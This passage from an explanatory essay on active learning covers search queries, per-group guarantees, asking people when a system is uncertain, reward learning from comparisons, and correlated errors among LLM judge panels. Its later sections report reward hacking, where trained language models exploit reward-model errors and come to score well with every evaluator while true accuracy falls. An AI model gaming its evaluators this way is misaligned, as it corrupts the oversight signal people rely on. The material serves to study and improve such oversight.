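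The new class needs a separate audit. The user chose intervals because of the errors in the first audit, so its labels are no longer an independent test.

### Asking a person for a counterexample

Random audits are slow to find rare errors, but a person may know where to look. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, give the example of a hate speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, while a simple web search quickly finds some. An editor monitoring the filter's output may also notice a clear case it missed.

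They turn this into a new kind of query, called search. The learner presents its set of surviving rules, and the person returns a labelled input that every survivor gets wrong, or reports that there is none. Such an input proves that the correct rule is not among the survivors, whereas a counterexample to a single rule might lie just beside that rule's boundary and reveal little.

The learner also needs a sequence of classes, each containing the one before. For the dose problem, these might be cutoffs, then intervals, then rules that allow two separate intervals. When H contains a perfect rule somewhere in the sequence, the basic algorithm, LARCH, works as follows.

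1. Ask the person for an input that every surviving rule mislabels.
2. If there is one, add it to the labels and move to the simplest class with a rule that fits them all.
3. If there is none, stop if the permitted error is already down to ε. Otherwise halve it.
4. Run CAL on the current class until it reaches the permitted error, then return to step 1.

In the dose example, once the surviving cutoffs are all near 0.5, the clinician might answer the search query with "0.95, not acceptable". No cutoff fits both this answer and the acceptable doses seen so far, so the learner moves on to intervals. Search also helps in the run where CAL deleted the best cutoff and ended up near 1. The clinician would answer with an acceptable dose, such as 0.7, and the learner would again move to intervals.

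In each pass through the steps, the learner either moves to a richer class or halves the permitted error. So if the perfect rule is in the k-th class after the first, the learner makes at most about k + log₂(1/ε) searches. With k = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about eight.

The reduction in ordinary labels can be much larger. For an arbitrary interval, one positive example from the person reduces the number of ordinary labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, the orders are 1,000 and 10. The disagreement coefficient of the intervals that contain the example is at most 4, however narrow the true interval is.

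A second version, A-LARCH, allows for noisy labels. Its label bound still includes the factor 1 + ν²/ε², but ν is now the lowest error rate in the whole sequence. For the dose problem with ε = 0.01, adding intervals to the sequence reduces that factor from 101 to 1. If the clinician's answers contain random mistakes, the error from those mistakes still counts toward ν.

A third version allows for searches that take more effort than labels. If one search takes as much effort as τ labels, the learner searches once after every τ labels. If it needs n labels and has to move up k classes, its total effort is at most about 2(n + kτ), counted in labels. For example, a learner that needs 500 labels and one move, with each search equivalent to 50 labels, would use the equivalent of at most about 1,100 labels.

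The theorems require the person's label on a counterexample to match the best rule in the whole sequence. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider this reasonable because the person chooses the example and can pick an unquestionable case, whereas in ordinary labelling the learner may present a borderline one. It is harder for the person to report correctly that no counterexample exists, because they would have to know this for every input on which the surviving rules agree. If they overlook one, the learner may stop without correcting the misfit. Unlike a random audit that finds no errors, a failed search for a counterexample gives no bound on the error rate.

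The user must also design the sequence of classes, and search cannot help if none of them comes close to the intended concept. The paper leaves open whether a general and computationally efficient method can achieve the same savings.

Search may still reveal a problem that audits cannot. If the question on the labelling form is whether a dose is effective rather than acceptable, every audit label will agree with a rule that approves overdoses. A clinician who sees the rule approve a dose of 0.95 might object anyway, which would expose the mistake in the form.

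### Guarantees for each group

Even after these checks, a low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of inputs and the rule is wrong on 1 per cent of the group. Those errors affect one input in 10,000, so a general audit needs about 30,000 labels for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. An audit that samples only from the group needs 299.

Multi-group learning builds this concern into the objective. The user names several groups, each with its own distribution of inputs, and the learner looks for the rule in H with the lowest error rate in its worst group. Rittler and Chaudhuri mention cancer detection, where models with good overall accuracy often miss rare subtypes.

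If the user in the dose example treats doses above 0.9 as a separate group, a cutoff at 0.5 is perfect for the lower doses but wrong about the entire upper group, so its worst-group error rate is 100 per cent. A cutoff at 1 correctly rejects every overdose but wrongly rejects 44 per cent of the lower group. No cutoff has a worst-group error rate below 44 per cent, so under this objective the learner returns one near 1. That cutoff avoids overdoses but is hardly useful, because it rejects almost every dose.

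The result shows that something is wrong with H. A cutoff of 0.5 classifies the lower doses perfectly and a cutoff of 1 classifies the upper ones perfectly, but no single cutoff does both. In the noisy version, where one answer in ten is flipped, the best error rate is 10 per cent for each group separately and for both together. A large gap between the separate and joint error rates therefore points to misfit rather than noise, although this comparison can reveal only misfit that affects the groups differently.

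Ordinary disagreement-based learning does not work for this objective. With one distribution, the surviving hypotheses make the same errors in the agreement region, so those errors cancel when the learner compares the hypotheses, but with several groups they help determine which group has the highest error. Rittler and Chaudhuri give an example with two hypotheses and two groups, where half of each group's inputs fall in the disagreement region. On the other half, both hypotheses are always right for the first group and wrong half the time for the second.

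| | Group 1, disagreement region only | Group 2, disagreement region only | Group 1, all inputs | Group 2, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 25% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Rule B | 34% | 0 | 17% | 25% |

A learner that compares the rules only on the disagreement region chooses rule A, whose worst-group error rate there is 33.3 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for rule B. Over all inputs, however, rule B is much better, with a worst-group error rate of 25 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for rule A.

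Their algorithm therefore also buys random labels in each group's agreement region, much like the audit described above, and adds the resulting error estimate to every survivor's score. For G groups, its label bound is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Gdθ²(ν²/ε² + 1) + G/ε²,

where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient of any group and ν is the best possible worst-group error rate. The last term pays for the labels in the agreement regions.

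*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* improved this to

θ(d + G)(ν²/ε² + 1) + Gν/ε²,

again up to constants and logarithmic factors. For ten groups with d = 10, θ = 2, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions give about 140,000 and 14,000. The paper also proves that learners which must output a rule from H cannot avoid the last term when ν is at least 8ε. When ν is at most ε/100, the learner no longer needs this term. The improved algorithm takes ν as an input, however, so the user needs an estimate of it before starting.

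All these methods require the user to name the groups beforehand and to be able to sample from each one. An unidentified cancer subtype cannot be one of the groups, so its patients have only whatever protection the guarantees for the named groups provide.

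## Letting AI systems decide when to ask a person

With audits, searches and named groups, a person has to choose where to look for mistakes. Some AI safety researchers want the system itself to detect when it needs a person. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists this as the first of eight research problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". A system should detect when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and ask a person only when necessary.

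A parable illustrates the problem. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious. They find that it has learned to measure brightness, because every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one.

The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions of it. In the version Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, which Taylor and colleagues cite, the network looks for tanks hidden in a wood. The story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

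The parable shows how two rules can fit the same data. One rule sorts pictures by the type of tank and the other by brightness. They differ only on Soviet tanks under cloud and American tanks in sunshine, and the training set contains neither. A learner that kept both rules would defer those pictures to a person, while one that kept only the brightness rule would misclassify them without signaling any uncertainty.

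### What the proposal took from active learning

Taylor and colleagues saw active learning as part of a solution. They call the surviving set the "plausible hypotheses" and say that some ambiguity remains as long as it contains more than one rule. If a person labels a picture of an American tank in sunshine, the label eliminates the brightness rule. They liken the disagreement coefficient θ to a measure of "local ambiguity", since it depends on how much the rules close to a given one disagree.

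θ helps to predict how soon such a system will stop asking questions, but not whether it will ask the important ones. In the dose example, the overdoses have no effect on it.

Most of the theory assumes either that the class of rules is very simple or that the system will meet the same distribution of inputs in use as in training. In the 2016 paper, Taylor and colleagues also objected that both assumptions are far too strong. For example, once the Soviets learn about the classifier, they may disguise their tanks as American ones, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. The earlier bound for shifted inputs helps only if someone can limit the shift beforehand, and an opponent will concentrate on the inputs that the system gets wrong.

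Average guarantees are also too weak when a single error may be serious. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that, after some period, a system would make no significant mistakes. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting 10,000 independent decisions all right, a system needs an error rate of about one in a million. They make the same objection to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels containing the right one in, for example, 95 per cent of cases.

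"Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, comes closer to what they wanted. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk by Taylor, presents it as a game. On each turn, the learner receives an input and either estimates the probability of a positive label or admits that it does not know. It loses if its estimate is off by more than ε. If it admits ignorance, it sees the label, but it must not do this too often. The inputs need not come from a fixed distribution.

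If the labels contain no mistakes and H is finite, a learner can answer when all the rules that fit every label so far agree, and ask a person when at least two of them differ. Each label it asks for then eliminates at least one rule. With 101 cutoffs, the learner asks at most 100 times and never gives a wrong answer, even if an opponent chooses the order of the inputs.

This argument works only if H contains a perfect rule. Taylor said in the talk that the real universe won't be in the class, because the hypotheses have to fit in the learner's head. A version of KWIK exists for classes with no perfect rule, but the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

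### Noticing an ambiguity and saving labels

Yudkowsky has doubted that finding ambiguities is the same problem as saving labels. In his example, a learner being taught to recognize tanks would probably pick up brightness first, because it is a simple concept. To find the exact cutoff, it might show the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, labels them all "not a tank", and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count as tanks. All its questions are about where the cutoff lies rather than whether brightness was the right concept.

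The dose learner fits this description. It used two thirds of its 3,462 labels to locate the lower limit more precisely and never tested whether there was an upper limit.

The two aims can differ even if the class contains the intended concept. Suppose one picture in a thousand shows a Soviet tank under cloud, and the rest are as in the parable. The brightness rule and the tank rule then disagree on only that thousandth of the pool. With ε = 0.01, A-squared may stop with both rules still in its surviving set, because either one meets the guarantee. Stopping there is right for saving labels, but if A-squared outputs the brightness rule, that rule will misclassify Soviet tanks in a war fought under cloud. The learner can still ask about such a picture later if it keeps the whole surviving set after training instead of a single rule.

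Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a system could represent ambiguity as one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, rather than as disagreement between rules. The system would be uncertain about the answers, with no separate uncertainty about which rule is correct.

Such a system needs a weaker assumption than a perfect rule in H. Let Q be the system's distribution over ways of labelling all the inputs, and P an unknown "true" one. The talk assumes a "grain of truth", which means that for some number k, every labelling f satisfies

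Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The probability of any event under P is then at most k times its probability under Q. If k = 1,000 and the system estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it will ever make a grave error, the true chance is at most one in a thousand.

In the dose example, a distribution that gave the clinician's range a probability of 0.001 would satisfy the condition with k = 1,000. A distribution over cutoffs alone gives that range probability zero, so no k is large enough. The approach lets a designer include many kinds of rule at low probability, but it does not protect against a concept the designer left out. Taylor and colleagues add that exact reasoning with a full joint distribution would be intractable, so a real system would need good approximations.

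### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers have since used disagreement-based queries to teach robots what a person wants. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used them to learn reward functions, which score a robot's states and actions. The robot plans movements that earn a high total score. Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult, so a person compares pairs of movements and the learner infers the function from the answers.

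Here a hypothesis is a reward function. When a person ranks a pair, their answer rules out the functions that rank it the other way. The method repeats four steps.

1. Find 16 neural networks that fit the answers so far, each of which is a reward function.
2. Plan new movements using the average of the 16 rewards, and form pairs of short segments.
3. Ask the person about ten pairs on which the networks disagree enough.
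4. Cut away the reward functions that the ten answers contradict.

If *a* of the 16 networks prefer one segment and *b* prefer the other, the disagreement score is 4*ab*/16². It is 0 when the networks all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The experiments required a score above 0.75, so at least five networks had to disagree with the majority. This threshold is sensible for saving labels because either answer to an evenly split question eliminates many candidates. It would be lax as a safety rule because the system would not ask a person when four of the 16 networks disagreed with the rest.

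The theory assumes that the person's true reward is in the class. If the person also answers every question correctly, the number of questions has the same bound as the number of labels that A-squared's successors need when ν = 0.

One wrong answer would delete the true reward, as in CAL. To prevent this, the user sets a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of wrong answers allowed in each batch. With γ = 0.2 and a batch of ten answers, the method keeps every reward function that matches at least eight of them. It then keeps the true reward as long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers.

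Xie and colleagues compared the method with a baseline from PEBBLE, an earlier system for learning rewards from preferences. The table gives average scores, measured with the true reward, on three simulated control tasks.

| Task | Planning with the true reward | Baseline, no wrong answers | Batch cutting, no wrong answers | Baseline, 30% wrong | Batch cutting, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
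| Balancing a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Two-legged walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

The two methods do about equally well when every answer is correct, but batch cutting does much better when many are wrong. On the walking task with 20 per cent wrong answers, setting γ to zero made the results much worse, while setting it to 30 per cent barely changed them.

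The "person" in these experiments was a program that ranked movements by the true reward and flipped a random selection of answers in each batch. In the main comparison, γ equalled the share of wrong answers. A real person's mistakes would be less regular. If each answer were wrong independently with probability 0.2, about a third of batches would contain more than two wrong answers. The chance that the true reward survived ten batches would be 2 per cent, though a similar reward might.

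The experiments test noise but not misfit. Suppose the person dislikes loud movements, but the robot's description of its state does not include sound. The person will then repeatedly contradict even the best available reward function on the same kind of pair. If such pairs make up more than a fraction γ of a batch, the method deletes that function.

### A committee is only a sample

The 16 networks are a committee, a group of trained models whose outputs a system compares. A system can compare a few models even when it can't list every surviving rule, but their agreement means less, because other rules in the class that fit equally well may still disagree. That can't happen when the whole surviving set agrees, since it includes every rule in the class that fits well enough.

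Suppose 5 per cent of the rules that fit would label an input differently from the rest. If the committee's 16 members were a random sample of all the rules that fit, there would be a 44 per cent chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of them came from that 5 per cent. The committee would need 59 members to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Training tends to find some rules much more often than others, so real committees are not random samples. Sixteen networks trained on the parable's photographs might all learn brightness. Xie and colleagues start their networks from different points to make them more varied. But when too few networks fit the answers, the method copies some that do and adds a little random noise, which restores the number of members without adding a new rule.

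As long as the error bounds hold, the surviving set contains h*, so a label that all its hypotheses agree on can be wrong only where h* is wrong. The members of a committee can also agree on a wrong label where h* is right, if none of them has learned anything like h*.

### Whether committee members make the same mistakes

Some of the evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, so it may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. Using several reward models should help if they make different errors.

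Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles in training and in choosing among finished responses. The ensembles did better than single reward models. They generalised better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in the later fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

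Later designs mostly tried to reduce the computing resources ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including ensembles that share most of one network and ensembles of small trainable add-ons. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one. That may produce a more reliable score, but it leaves no separate members whose disagreement could trigger a question.

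In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models scored a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The scores were smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the ensemble's score kept rising while true accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The language model seemed to have found strategies that got high scores from all the evaluators.

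Disagreement gives no warning of this. Suppose three judges overrate a response by 3, 4 and 5 points, so their average is 4 points too high. Three other judges with errors of −1, 0 and 1 have a correct average, but their scores differ by the same amounts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states the general result that disagreement reveals the errors specific to each judge but not an error they all share. Comparing the judges cancels the shared error, just as comparing the surviving hypotheses in A-squared cancels their mistakes in the agreement region.

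*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures.

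A common way to express the loss of independence is the effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula counts each uncorrelated judge separately but counts judges that always err together as one. Three studies applied it to panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data.

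| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models in the third row were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors means that when one is wrong, another is wrong too about 60 per cent of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

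A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### Disagreement as one signal among several

Kohli's results show how useful disagreement can be and how much it misses. The panel judged 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The counts below follow from the accuracies Kohli reports.

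| | Items | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 319 | 29 |
| At least one judge disagrees | 681 | 251 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 |

If the panel deferred whenever a judge dissented, people would see 90 per cent of its mistakes. Deferring the same number of cases at random would show them 68 per cent. The error rate among the cases the panel answered itself would fall from 28 to 9 per cent.

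However, people would have to handle two thirds of all the items, and the panel's majority was already right on about 430 of those 681. The remaining 9 per cent error rate is far above the 0.02 per cent that Kohli calculates for independent judges, so treating a unanimous vote of nine as near certainty would badly understate the risk.

Correlated errors harm a unanimity rule less than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed could be wrong on at most 1.6 per cent of all questions. However, a single weak model could force that system to ask a person.

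Adding different kinds of model can make the signal more informative. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, so they would also raise many false alarms.

Whether a system can safely skip a question when its models agree depends on why it would ask. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses disagreement to choose which prompts a person should annotate to find the best of several language models. The method never requests an annotation when all the models give the same response, and it needed up to 72 per cent fewer annotations than competing methods. Skipping those prompts does not affect the choice of model,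 because all the models would get the same score on them. But a system that used the same rule to decide when to ask for help would never ask about a prompt on which all its models gave the same wrong response, so the error would go undetected.

Optimisation makes shared errors more dangerous. Suppose every judge on a panel would wrongly approve the same 3 per cent of possible responses. The panel looks reliable on randomly chosen responses. But if a language model generates 100 independent candidates, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls in that 3 per cent, and a system that picks the highest score may well choose it. Error rates measured on ordinary inputs, such as Kohli's 9 per cent, can therefore greatly understate the errors of a system that searches for responses its judges will approve.

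These are good reasons not to make disagreement the only trigger for deferral. The problems that Taylor and colleagues raised in 2016 also remain open. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for principled methods that let a system pass on unsafe or uncertain cases while the overseer learns as much as possible and the total loss stays bounded. It also notes that training on new inputs as they arrive guarantees only average performance, so a single grave error could still occur.

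Other triggers can catch some of the errors that disagreement misses. Random audits of unanimous cases can reveal shared errors, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find mistakes the judges share. A novelty detector can flag inputs unlike the training data, though it would miss the overdoses, which made up a tenth of the doses in the pool.

A fixed rule about which decisions are dangerous can help even if nobody knows exactly where the class fails. After its third round, the dose learner defers only doses between 0.48 and 0.52, and it approves every overdose. If the hospital also requires a clinician to check any dose above 0.85, the learner defers 19 per cent of doses instead of 4, and its error rate on the rest falls from 10.4 per cent to zero. The hospital can set this rule without knowing that the limit is 0.9, as long as it knows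 that high doses can be dangerous.
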